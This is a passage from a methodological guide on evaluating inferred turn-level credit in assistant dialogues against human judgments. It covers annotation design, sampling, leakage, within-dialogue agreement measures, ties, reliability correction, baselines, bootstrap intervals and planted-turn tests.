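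However, Ultes and colleagues point out that asking participants to rate every exchange makes a phone call longer and may put them off calling again. They recommend having experts rate recordings instead. Wang and colleagues avoided interrupting participants by asking for ratings after the conversation, but by then the participants knew how it had ended.

Outside judges can miss what mattered to the user. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) studied open-ended chats between Alexa and its users. An annotator marked each reply as appropriate or not, then rated the whole chat. The average mark had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' ratings of the chats, but only 0.16 with the users' own ratings. An automatic measure of sentiment in the users' speech had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that annotators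 missed the tone of voice because they worked from transcripts, and that users may have forgotten earlier parts of the chat.

The 0.50 may partly reflect one person's consistency, since the same annotator rated both the turns and the dialogues. ConTurE, a set of 119 written dialogues that Ghazarian and colleagues released with the paper, avoids this problem because different workers did the two kinds of rating. The mean turn rating still correlated with the overall dialogue ratings at 0.45 (Pearson) and 0.48 (Spearman). Outside readers thus agree moderately with one another, even when they agree very little with users.

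Bodigutla and colleagues found a much higher figure, 0.76, which shows that outsiders' ratings can sometimes substitute for users' own. Their users worked toward set goals, their annotators heard the audio, and they compared the two groups' ratings of the same turns. Ghazarian and colleagues instead compared an average over turns with a rating of the whole chat.

If the conversation score came from the user, the user is the natural judge of the turns. If outside readers judged them instead, the inferred rewards could describe the user's reaction correctly and still disagree with the readers. If the score came from an outside rater or a language model, outside readers can judge the turns. When only a few users are willing to label turns, outside readers can label the same ones. The agreement between the two groups shows how much of a method's apparent error could come from their different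 viewpoints.

Outsiders also disagree among themselves, so most collections have several of them rate each turn. Three workers rated each ConTurE turn from 0 to 2, and the majority rating became the turn's label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31. In *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) also had three judges rate each turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median Spearman correlation between two judges was 0.403. Deriu and Cieliebak combined the ratings with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to reliable annotators. MACE's average confidence was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

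A model of this kind can filter out careless workers, but it may also discount a careful judge with unusual taste. Researchers should keep every individual rating as well as the combined label so that they can correct for unreliable judges later.

### What the judge sees

Judges' ratings depend on how much of the dialogue they read. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowd workers rate the same movie recommendations after reading none, some or all of the preceding dialogue. Workers who had read less gave higher ratings, probably because they couldn't see which of the user's wishes the recommendation had ignored. The table gives the workers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

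| Preceding dialogue shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Workers who rated usefulness, unlike those who rated relevance, also saw the user's next message. That message was direct feedback on the reply, which would explain why the usefulness raters agreed fairly well even with no earlier dialogue. The experiment covered only 40 dialogues, so the drop to 0.56 may be due to chance.

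For long dialogues, Siro and colleagues found that showing the user's first request instead of the full history gave similarly consistent ratings with much less reading. They also tried GPT-4 summaries. Summaries are risky for checking credit assigned by a language model, because a model has already selected which parts of the conversation the human judges see.

Researchers differ on whether judges should see what came after a turn. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had annotators rate satisfaction without seeing the user's next sentence. Bodigutla and colleagues showed annotators the full conversation and told them to use follow-up reactions, such as a user rephrasing the request. Ratings based only on the past conversation suit a test of the turn reward model, while ratings based on the full conversation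 suit a test of offline credit.

The same judges can rate turns both with and without hindsight. They read the dialogue in order and rate each selected turn before seeing what follows. After reaching the end, they rate the same turns again. This order is necessary because judges can't forget the ending once they have read it. A suggestion that the user first dismisses and later adopts may well get a low rating the first time and a high one the second. The difference between a turn's two ratings measures how much hindsight changes the judgment.

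Judges should not know the conversation score. Someone who knows that the user gave 2 out of 10 will look for turns to blame, and their turn ratings then become another way of dividing that score among the turns. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had five workers per dialogue rate three responses before rating the dialogue as a whole. The workers could not go back and change their turn ratings to fit their overall rating. The relevance of a turn had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 with the overall impression.

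With that order, a worker who has just marked down two replies may still mark down the dialogue to match. If a study also needs new conversation scores, they should come from different people, as with ConTurE. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), annotators also rated the turns while the users themselves rated the dialogues.

Judges should not see the inferred credit or the reasons behind it either. Mendonça and colleagues asked five annotators to rate 100 responses, then showed them the faults GPT-4 had listed, but not its scores, and let them revise. The correlation between the annotators' combined ratings and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The annotators changed their ratings only for responses in which GPT-4 had listed a fault, and most changes lowered the rating. Whether they noticed real faults or deferred to the model,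 their revised ratings are no longer independent evidence about GPT-4.

Two recent studies blinded their annotators thoroughly. The annotators for *CIRCLED* (2026), a dataset of image-search dialogues, had already seen some of the material while helping to build the dataset, so the researchers shuffled the 50 sessions, gave them anonymous identifiers, and withheld their origin and the language model's ratings. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes a similar procedure that also hid which model wrote the text and recorded the annotators' confidence. When turns are chosen for labeling by their credit, the order of presentation can reveal that credit, so judges should see the turns in dialogue order rather than grouped by credit.

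### Which turns to label

When conversations are short, judges can label every turn. Most of the collections in the table did so.

| Collection | Judges per turn | Dialogues | Turns labeled per dialogue | Labeled turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, used by Ultes | 3 experts | 200 | All, about 24 | 4,885 |
| Deriu and Cieliebak | 3 crowd workers | 500 | All 10 | 5,000 |
| ConTurE, by Ghazarian and colleagues | 3 crowd workers | 119 | All, about 9 | About 1,070 |
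| Siro and colleagues, 2022 | 5 crowd workers | 40 | 3, hand-picked | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | The participant | 1,833 | All, about 4 | 8,060 |

Conversations as long as CANDOR's have too many turns to label them all on most budgets, so researchers have to choose which ones to label. Random sampling gives every turn in a conversation the same chance of selection, and it needs no correction if the number of labels is proportional to the conversation's length. With three labels per conversation, turns from long conversations need more weight. But most of the turns that random sampling selects will be unremarkable. In Wang and colleagues' data, 84% of turns got a 4 or a 5. If poor turns were spread independently, three turns from one conversation would all be satisfactory about 60% of the time, and those three labels couldn't show whether the inferred rewards pick out a poor turn.

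Siro and colleagues picked their three responses by hand in the 2022 study. People who pick turns tend to choose ones where something happens, and those are probably the easiest for both judges and redistribution methods. Agreement will then look better than it would over all turns. Weighting the turns can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely the researchers were to pick each one.

Labeling only the turns that show a particular feature has a similar drawback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) starts from an older set of 101 user turns in which people had found positive or negative feedback. Because such a set can't show how often users give no feedback, the paper also labels all 443 user turns in 109 conversations.

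Stratified sampling divides the turns into groups and draws at random from each. It can guarantee labels for rare cases while keeping the selection probabilities known. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), for example, samples conversations by length so that its ratings cover short and long ones. For checking credit, the most useful groupings are by the turn's position and by the credit it was assigned.

Drawing two turns from each third of a conversation guarantees early, middle and late turns, and allows comparisons within each third. With only one turn from each third, two turns from the same third never appear together, and weighting can't correct for comparisons that had no chance of being selected.

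Grouping turns by credit guarantees enough of them at the extremes, where undeserved credit would do the most damage in training. The table shows an invented example with 2,000 turns and 300 labels.

| Credit | Turns | Labeled | Weight per label | Judged poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 200 | 100 | 2 | 50% |
| Middle | 1,600 | 100 | 16 | 15% |
| Highest tenth | 200 | 100 | 2 | 10% |

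Each label's weight is the number of turns it represents, which is one divided by the turn's chance of selection. Without weights, 25% of turns appear poor, but the weighted estimate is (200 × 0.50 + 1,600 × 0.15 + 200 × 0.10) / 2,000 = 18%.

Correlations need the same weights, because having many extreme turns in the sample inflates the correlations. If credit is normally distributed and linearly related to the ratings, with a true correlation of 0.30, the unweighted correlation in this sample would be about 0.43. For comparisons between two turns, the weight is one divided by the chance that both entered the sample. If three turns are drawn at random from ten, that chance is 1 in 15.

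Unequal weights reduce precision. A common approximation for the effective number of labels is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each label. Here it gives 152, so the 300 labels estimate an overall average about as precisely as 152 labels on randomly chosen turns would. Grouping by one method's credit also makes the sample less useful for other methods, because the turns they give extreme credit may fall in the thinly sampled middle. A comparison of several methods should group turns by position alone or by every method's credit.

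The sample should also include replies the assistant writes after training. Deriu and Cieliebak trained a model on their turn ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.57 with human ratings in unseen conversations. When they used the model as a reward, the reward rose but the dialogues became incoherent. They believe their rated turns included too few of the very bad replies that appear during training, such as empty or repeated ones. Labels from existing dialogues alone would not have revealed this weakness.

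### How many labels

Turns from the same dialogue share a user, a topic and often a judge, so each extra label from that dialogue adds less information. The *design effect* measures this loss as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labeled turns per dialogue and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same dialogue. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels. The table assumes ρ = 0.2 and an observed correlation of 0.3 between credit and judgments.

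| Design | Labels | Design effect | Independent labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 turns in each of 200 dialogues | 600 | 1.4 | 429 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| 3 turns in each of 67 dialogues | 201 | 1.4 | 144 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| 10 turns in each of 20 dialogues | 200 | 2.8 | 71 | 0.07 to 0.50 |

The intervals come from converting the correlation r to z = artanh(r) (Fisher's transformation), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. For n = 429, z is 0.310 ± 0.095. About 200 labels are twice as informative when they come from 67 dialogues as when they come from 20. The last design can hardly distinguish a nearly useless method from a rather good one.

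A judge who has read a long conversation can rate several of its turns in little extra time, which is a reason to collect more labels per dialogue. If reading a dialogue takes as long as rating c turns, the most efficient number of turns to rate per dialogue is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). At ρ = 0.2, this is 4 turns when reading takes as long as four ratings, and 6 when it takes as long as nine.

These figures are for pooled agreement. Within-dialogue agreement uses only the differences between turns of the same dialogue, so m labels in one dialogue provide m − 1 pieces of information. Labeling ten turns in each of 20 dialogues then provides 180, and labeling three turns in each of 67 dialogues provides 134. The first design provides more information, but 20 dialogues may be too few to represent the rest, especially if a method works well in some and badly in others.

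People who contribute many conversations create the same problem on a larger scale. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study each rated about 70 turns. If ratings by the same person correlated at only 0.1, the design effect would be 7.9, and the 8,060 labels would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

The design effect formula is exact for averages but only approximate for correlations, and ρ is a guess until a pilot study estimates it. The final analysis can avoid the formula by resampling whole conversations, or whole users if they have several conversations each, and recalculating the correlation each time.

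### Keeping the labels out of the method

All turns from one conversation should go in the same set, either training or test. When Ultes let turns from the same dialogue fall in both sets, a test example could be a training example with one exchange added, because the neural network predicted Interaction Quality from the dialogue up to each exchange. Its predictions then had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the experts' ratings, and on average it recognised 78% of the cases at each of the five rating levels. When Ultes kept whole dialogues apart, the figures fell to 0.78 and 53%.

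The split should also keep all of a user's conversations on the same side. A method that has learned from a person's other conversations may pick up that person's habits, which may be why copied ratings did surprisingly well in Wang and colleagues' study. They let their evaluator use a person's ratings from other kinds of task because they wanted to predict the satisfaction of known users. A test of credit for new users needs people whose conversations were not used to develop the method.

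Dialogues that share a starting context, scenario or template also need to be kept together. Deriu and Cieliebak started five chatbots from the same 100 contexts, so they kept all the dialogues from each context together. In a separate test, they held out all the dialogues of one chatbot at a time, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.54.

When the test concerns offline credit, the conversation scores don't have to be held out. The method needs a score to divide among the turns, so it may receive the scores of the test conversations, but never their turn judgments. The turn reward model should have had no exposure to the test conversations, because it could have memorised the credit for their turns.

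Finally, before anyone opens the labels, the researchers should fix the prompt, the model version, the random seeds and settings such as K, calculate credit for every test turn, and store the results with a date. They should also record beforehand which measure of agreement they will use to judge the method.

Repeated use of the test labels can create agreement by chance. Suppose ten prompts each have a true correlation of 0.3 and their measurement errors are independent. The best of the ten would score about 0.47 on average with ten turns in each of 20 dialogues, and about 0.37 with three turns in each of 200. Real prompts share some of their errors because they are scored against the same labels, so the inflation would be smaller. A team should adjust and choose prompts on other conversations from other users, and use the test labels only to score the prompt it selects.

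## Measuring agreement between inferred credit and human judgments

Each labeled turn has two numbers, a human mark and an inferred credit. The easiest way to compare them is to calculate one correlation across all labeled turns from all conversations. This *pooled agreement* can be high even when the credit contains no information about individual turns.

### Why pooled agreement misleads

Suppose a judge marks the three turns of one conversation 5, 4 and 3, and the three turns of another 3, 2 and 1. A method that divides credit equally within each conversation gives every turn in the first a credit of 2 and every turn in the second a credit of 1. The mean mark is 3 and the mean credit is 1.5. The products of the deviations from these means sum to 3, and the squared deviations sum to 10 for the marks and 1.5 for the credits, so the Pearson correlation across all six turns is 3/√(10 × 1.5)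 = 0.77. The correlation is high even though the credits don't distinguish between turns in the same conversation.

The correlation arises because the first conversation has both the higher marks and the higher credits. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, give a formula that splits a pooled correlation into two parts:

r_pooled = r_between × √(B_m × B_c) + r_within × √((1 − B_m)(1 − B_c))

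Here r_between is the correlation between the dialogues' average marks and average credits, and r_within is the correlation between the turns' deviations from those averages. B_m and B_c are the proportions of the variance in marks and in credits that lie between dialogues. When credit is split equally among the turns of each dialogue, it varies only between dialogues, so B_c is 1 and the second term disappears. Since 60% of the variance in the marks lies between the two dialogues, the result is √0.6, or 0.77. The formula assumes that marks and credits vary in the same way within every dialogue. It holds approximately for Spearman correlations.

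Now suppose the credits are 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, which reverses the judge's order in both conversations. Both shares are still 0.6, so the pooled correlation is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Pooled agreement can therefore be positive even when a method misorders every pair of turns within each conversation.

Something similar happens in machine translation, where researchers compare automatic scores with human ratings of many translations of the same text. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, include a scorer that uses only the source text and so gives every translation of a text the same score. Its correlation with the human ratings was zero within texts, but its pooled correlation was 0.262, which placed it 13th of 26 scorers, ahead of the long-established BLEU at 0.149. Pooling can also change which scorer ranks first. In a comparison of English–German scorers in *Which Metrics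 Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the one with the highest correlation within texts came fifth when the ratings were pooled.

Redistribution is especially prone to this problem because the conversation score affects the credit of every turn. Credits therefore tend to be higher in successful conversations, where judges probably give higher marks too. Yu and colleagues compared the credits GPT-4o assigned with human annotations but don't state whether they calculated the correlations within conversations.

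Pooled agreement helps show whether a credit of 2 means the same in one conversation as in another, which can matter in training, as the gap between direct and scaled credit suggested. But it should appear alongside within-dialogue agreement, never in place of it.

### Measures of within-dialogue agreement

The table applies six measures to the six-turn example from the first section, in which the judge's marks were 4, 3, 1, 4, 3 and 4. The last two columns show whether each measure stays the same when someone adds a different constant to each dialogue's credits, or multiplies them by a different positive number for each dialogue.

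| Measure | Flat credit | Rising credit | Matching credit | Survives separate offsets | Survives separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Undefined | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation of deviations | Undefined | 0 | 0.99 | Yes | No |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on sign | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Worst turn found | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
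| Best turn found | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

*Rank correlation* is the Spearman correlation ρ_d between marks and credits in each dialogue d, averaged over all D dialogues: (1/D) Σ ρ_d. It suits a general check of whether the credit puts turns in the right order. It is very coarse in short dialogues. With three turns and no ties, ρ_d can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so a reliable average needs many dialogues. It also ignores the size of differences. If a judge gives five turns a 4 and one turn a 3, ρ_d depends entirely on where the credit ranks that slightly weaker turn.

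The *correlation of deviations* keeps the size of the differences. It subtracts each dialogue's average from its marks and credits, then calculates one Pearson correlation over the deviations from all dialogues:

r = Σ (m − m̄_d)(c − c̄_d) / √(Σ (m − m̄_d)² × Σ (c − c̄_d)²)

where m and c are a turn's mark and credit, and m̄_d and c̄_d are their averages in its dialogue. This is the same quantity as the *repeated measures correlation* that Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, recommend for several measurements of the same person. They write that it stays the same even after a different linear transformation of each person's data. That is true of offsets but not of scales. If the marks are 1, 2, 3 in each of two dialogues and the credits are 1, 2, 3 and 3, 6, 9, the order is perfect in both, but the correlation is only 0.89. Direct and scaled credit in SOTOPIA-RL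 differ by just such a factor in each dialogue, so they can get different values on this measure.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose a measure similar to the correlation of deviations, which correlates the differences between all pairs of translations of the same text. When every dialogue has the same number of turns, the two measures give the same result. In their tests, the pairwise measure was less affected by random noise than a measure based on order alone, but a single extreme value could distort it badly. Researchers who use either measure should therefore check for extreme credits first.

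*Pairwise accuracy* uses every pair of turns in a dialogue to which the judge gave different marks. If C is the number of pairs that the credit puts in the judge's order, D the number it puts in the opposite order and T the number to which it gives equal credit, then

accuracy = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

Chance agreement is 0.5, and a value of 0.7 means the better turn got more credit in 70% of pairs, counting ties as half. The measure is easy to explain, and it also works when judges compared two turns directly instead of marking them. Like rank correlation, it counts a trivial misordering as heavily as a serious one. Researchers should calculate it for each dialogue before averaging so that long dialogues don't dominate the result, since a dialogue of 24 turns has 276 pairs and one of 4 turns has 6.

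*Agreement on sign* is the share of turns where credit is negative if the judge found the turn bad and non-negative otherwise. It matters directly for training methods that use negative rewards to discourage replies. The table counts marks below 3 as bad, so flat credit agrees with the judge on five turns out of six simply because five turns were acceptable. With Wang and colleagues' ratings, credit that is positive for every turn would be right 84% of the time if a 4 or a 5 counts as good.

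Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side uses each label. If the inferred credit is always positive, p_o equals p_e and kappa is zero. In real data, kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, three annotators agreed unanimously on 84% of items for one language, but their kappa (Fleiss's version, for more than two raters) was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero. When bad turns are rare, it also helps to report separately the share of bad turns that got negative credit and the share of good turns that did not.

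No correction makes the sign meaningful if zero is arbitrary. Credit from a regression may be too high by a constant, and Yu and colleagues' credit cannot be negative. Agreement on sign is useful only when a method's zero is supposed to mean that a turn made no difference and the judges' scale has a corresponding neutral point.

The *rate of finding the worst turn* is the share of dialogues in which the turn with the least credit also has the lowest mark. The rate for the best turn works the same way. Both concern the extremes, where wrong credit does the most damage. If several turns tie for the lowest credit, the method scores the probability that a random pick among them is right, which is one in six for flat credit in the example. The chance rate belongs beside the result because it depends on the length of the dialogue and on how many turns share the lowest mark. These rates are also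 sensitive to noise, since one careless mark can change which turn counts as worst. If judges labeled only three turns of a long conversation, the rate shows whether the credit finds the worst of those three, which is much easier than finding the worst turn in the whole conversation.

### Ties and constant credit

Redistribution methods produce many ties. IRCR gives every turn in a dialogue the same credit, and a language model that scores turns on a coarse scale often repeats values. The treatment of ties can determine which method looks best, as *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed for translation metrics.

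When all the credits in a dialogue are equal, its rank correlation is undefined, and software usually leaves the dialogue out of the average. A method can therefore raise its average by giving constant credit wherever the turns are hard to rank. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by rounding a scorer's output into a few wide bands. The scores for difficult texts became tied, so those texts dropped out and the average correlation rose by a large margin. The same problem had already affected real rankings. The scorer MaTESe had an average correlation of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

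When a method gives every turn in a dialogue the same credit, its correlation with the human marks is undefined and should count as zero, as Dilanni and Deutsch treat it in their own measure. Suppose a method orders the turns perfectly in half of the dialogues and gives flat credit in the rest. Leaving out the undefined cases gives an average correlation of 1, while counting them as zero gives 0.5. If the human judges gave every turn in a dialogue the same mark, that dialogue can't test any method's ordering and should be dropped for every method.

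Pairwise accuracy gives half a point for tied credit, which is the expected score from guessing at random. An older rule in translation research counted such ties as errors. Under that rule, breaking one scorer's ties at random raised its result from −0.344 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information.

Ties in the human marks are harder to deal with. Skipping tied pairs is reasonable when the scale is coarse, because two turns marked 4 may still differ in quality. But skipping them can hide a serious fault. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, the human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and a scorer outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Every pair with different human scores is in the right order, so the accuracy is 1. If these were six turns in sequence, the credit would rise with position and differ among the four turns that have the same human score.

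Deutsch and colleagues' version of pairwise accuracy includes all pairs and counts a predicted tie as correct if the human scores are also tied. The scorer in the example then gets 0.60. But a scorer can do fairly well on this measure by always predicting a tie. On English–German translations, where 53% of pairs had tied human scores, such a scorer got 0.534 and the best real one got 0.605. Scorers with continuous output almost never predict exact ties, so Deutsch and colleagues also treat differences below a threshold as ties, and pick the threshold that gives each scorer its best result on the test data. Doing this for inferred credit would mean tuning the method on the held-out marks. Researchers can choose the threshold on other dialogues instead, but it may work poorly if judges gave ties more or less often in those dialogues.

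### Judges' agreement as a limit

Even perfect credit would not correlate perfectly with human marks, because the marks contain errors. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in the marks that would recur if other, equally good judges rated the same turns. With a reliability of 0.6, perfect credit would on average correlate with the marks at √0.6, or 0.77. (The pooled example gave the same figure only because 0.6 happened to appear there too.)

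Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum estimates what the correlation would be with error-free marks. An observed 0.45 becomes 0.45/0.77 = 0.58. The full formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, corrects for errors in both quantities:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability of marks × reliability of credit)

When measuring agreement between inferred credit and human judgments, it is better to correct only for inconsistency in the human marks. If a language model assigns different credit each time it runs, those differences go into the training rewards, so correcting for them would estimate the agreement of a more consistent method than the one the developer uses.

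The reliability has to be that of the ratings used in the analysis. If researchers average the ratings of k judges, and those ratings correlate at r with one another, the reliability of the average is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), the Spearman–Brown formula. For three judges whose ratings correlate at 0.33, the average has a reliability of 0.6. Using 0.33 by mistake would raise the observed correlation of 0.45 to 0.78 after correction. When only the participant rated the turns, researchers can at best ask the same person to rate some of them again. People usually agree with themselves more than with each other, as *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) found for almost all of its datasets.

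That paper also proposes that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper limit on how well a classifier can do. For correlations, the limit is higher than the agreement between annotators. If two judges correlate at 0.40, the errors of both lower that figure. Perfect credit would have no errors, so it would correlate with either judge at √0.40, or about 0.63. A method that correlates with a single judge at 0.50 therefore does better than a second judge but is still well below the limit.

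A method can also exceed this limit by learning the habits of particular judges. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) gives this explanation for why models that classify brain recordings did better on one dataset than agreement between experts would suggest. A single team had labeled the data, so a model could learn to reproduce that team's judgment. The same risk arises when a method is checked against turn judgments from the people whose ratings shaped its prompt.

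The correction assumes that errors add to the true values and are independent of those values and of each other (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020, *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*). The last condition may fail because the judges' ratings and the inferred credit share a bias. Suppose the credit is unrelated to quality, but both the credit and the ratings are higher for long replies, which produces a correlation of 0.30. With a reliability of 0.6, the correction raises this to 0.39, further from the true value of zero. Errors also depend on the true values when many turns deserve the top mark, because a judge can't overrate a turn that deserves a 5.

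Another mistake is to correct a within-dialogue correlation using a reliability calculated over pooled turns. Judges often agree on which conversations went well, and that agreement raises the pooled reliability without helping to order the turns within a conversation. Suppose errors make up 0.4 of the variance in the marks, true differences between dialogues 0.3 and true differences within dialogues 0.3. The pooled reliability is 0.6, but the within-dialogue reliability is only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 0.43. Correcting a within-dialogue correlation of 0.45 with the within-dialogue reliability gives 0.69, whereas the pooled reliability gives 0.58. Researchers can estimate the within-dialogue reliability by correlating the judges' deviations from their own averages in each dialogue.

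Low reliability also makes the correction unstable. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological experiments in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. They also point out that the downward bias in the observed correlation is removed by running more trials per person, not by adding participants. Likewise, labeling more dialogues narrows the interval around the observed correlation but leaves it too low. Only better or more judgments of each turn bring it closer to the true value. The observed correlation should therefore be the main result, with the corrected one beside it.

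### Baselines to beat

A correlation of 0.3 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the correlations simpler methods get on the same labels. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel" scorers, including one that saw only the source text, to expose faults in the evaluation itself. For inferred credit, four baselines are worth including.

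A baseline that splits the reward equally among a dialogue's turns must score exactly at chance within that dialogue, so any other result means ties are being handled incorrectly. The baseline's correlation with human judgments, pooled across dialogues, shows how much agreement comes from differences between dialogues alone. A method whose pooled correlation is no higher than the baseline's has not shown that it can distinguish between turns in the same dialogue.

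A position baseline predicts each turn's mark from the average mark at the same place in other conversations. Judges may mark closing turns higher than opening ones, and a method that favours late turns would then agree with them regardless of what the turns contain. If a method beats this baseline, position can't be the whole explanation for its agreement with the judges, but it may still contribute. Checking for that contribution requires further tests, such as a partial correlation that holds position constant.

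Sentiment is a stronger baseline. The simplest version scores the user's next message from negative to positive and assigns that score to the assistant's turn. If inferred credit does no better, it may reflect little more than the user's mood. This comparison is fair for offline credit, which can use the next message, but not for a turn reward model, which never sees it. A suitable baseline for a turn reward model is the one Ghazarian and colleagues trained to predict the sentiment of the next message from the dialogue up to and including the reply. Trained without human turn labels, it reached a correlation of 0.34 with turn judgments on written chats. Their sentiment scores came from speech as well as text. When they tried text alone, a user's plain "no" to a question counted as negative even if the question was good, so a baseline that uses only text may be too easy to beat.

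The last baseline is a language model that rates each turn from the same transcript without being given the conversation score. It should be the same model that divides the score, with as few changes to the prompt as possible. Language models can already recognize helpful replies well, and their credit could match human marks for that reason alone. Only an improvement over this baseline suggests that the score helped to identify the better turns. In SOTOPIA-RL, multiplying the weights by a positive goal score can't change their order within a conversation, so the score could affect within-dialogue agreement only by influencing the weights themselves. The baseline may agree better with human ratings of quality and still explain the score less well, so a better result for the baseline counts against the inferred credit's judgment-faithfulness but leaves its score-faithfulness open.

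### Intervals and comparisons between methods

Because turns from the same conversation are not independent, intervals should come from resampling whole conversations, or whole users if they contributed several each. For conversations, the steps are:

1. From the D conversations in the test, draw D at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labeled turns of each drawn conversation together, with their marks, credits and sampling weights.
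3. Recalculate the measure.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The pilot study *Feasibility of Gamified EEG Neurofeedback Combined with Adaptive Working-Memory Training* measured 20 people at three stages. An earlier version of the analysis treated the results as 60 independent observations, even though each person contributed three. The published version bases its conclusions on repeated measures correlations and resamples people to get the intervals. Intervals from resampling only 20 or so units still tend to be somewhat too narrow.

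A corrected correlation needs the same treatment, with the reliability recalculated in every round, because the reliability is an estimate too.

To compare two methods, researchers should calculate both on the same conversations drawn in each round and record the difference. This removes much of the variation that arises because some conversations are hard for every method. Suppose two methods have average pairwise accuracies of 0.65 and 0.60 over 100 dialogues. Each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.25 across dialogues, and the correlation between the two methods' accuracies is 0.7. Ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval for the difference of 0.05 ± 0.07, which includes zero. Accounting for it narrows the interval to 0.05 ± 0.04, which excludes zero. Comparing two published intervals by eye ignores the pairing, and overlapping intervals don't establish that two methods are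 equally good.

The same paired comparison should include the baselines. The difference between a method and the strongest baseline, with its interval, is usually more informative than the method's correlation alone.

### What a report should state

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the patterns in disagreements. For a test of inferred credit, readers also need to know the following:

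- the question the judges answered, who they were, and how much of the dialogue they saw
- the number of users, conversations, labeled turns and judges per turn, and how the researchers chose the turns
- whether the test concerns offline credit or the turn reward model, with the model version, prompt and random seeds
- the main measure, when the researchers chose it, and whether they averaged over dialogues or over pairs
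- the treatment of ties and constant credit, and how many pairs and dialogues dropped out
- within-dialogue and pooled agreement as separate figures
- the judges' reliability within dialogues, with the observed correlation and any corrected one
- results for all four baselines on the same turns, and paired differences from the method
- the unit of resampling, the number of rounds and the resulting intervals
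- the kinds of turn on which credit and judges disagree most, with examples
- every mark and credit as data, where privacy allows, so that others can calculate a different measure

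## Planting known good and bad turns in synthetic dialogues

Human judgments of turns contain errors, which limit how closely even perfectly inferred rewards can match them. Researchers can avoid this limit by writing a turn whose quality they know, putting it into a dialogue and checking what reward it gets. This also shows whether the reward changes when a single turn changes, which judgments of existing dialogues can't show. But the dialogue is artificial, and a planted mistake may be easier to detect than one an assistant makes by itself.

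### The procedure

A planting test has six steps:

1. Choose a base dialogue in which the assistant does reasonably well throughout.
2. Pick one assistant turn and write a good, a neutral and a bad version of it, with about the same length, tone and format.
3. Make one copy of the dialogue for each version, and do the same with other dialogues so that the planted turns fall at varied positions.
4. Obtain a new conversation score for each copy.
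5. Run the redistribution method on every copy with the same settings.
6. Compare the credits across the copies.

Suppose a user wants a train that reaches Leeds before noon and asks for a refundable ticket. The good version offers a train that arrives at 11:15 and confirms that the ticket is refundable. The neutral version offers the same train and doesn't mention refunds. The bad version offers a train that arrives at 12:50. This reply is as polite and fluent as the others, so only a reader who remembers the request can tell it is wrong. A rude or garbled reply would test only whether the method recognises those flaws.

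The neutral version is needed because a newly written turn may get credit or blame just for differing in style from the turns around it. Comparing the bad version with the neutral one removes most of that effect if the same person writes all three versions. Judges who don't know which version is which should also rate the turns. If they don't rank the three versions in the intended order, the quality of the planted turn is uncertain.

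### What to measure

The *hit rate* is the share of dialogues in which the planted turn gets the least credit if it is bad, or the most credit if it is good. Ties are scored as in the rate of finding the worst turn.

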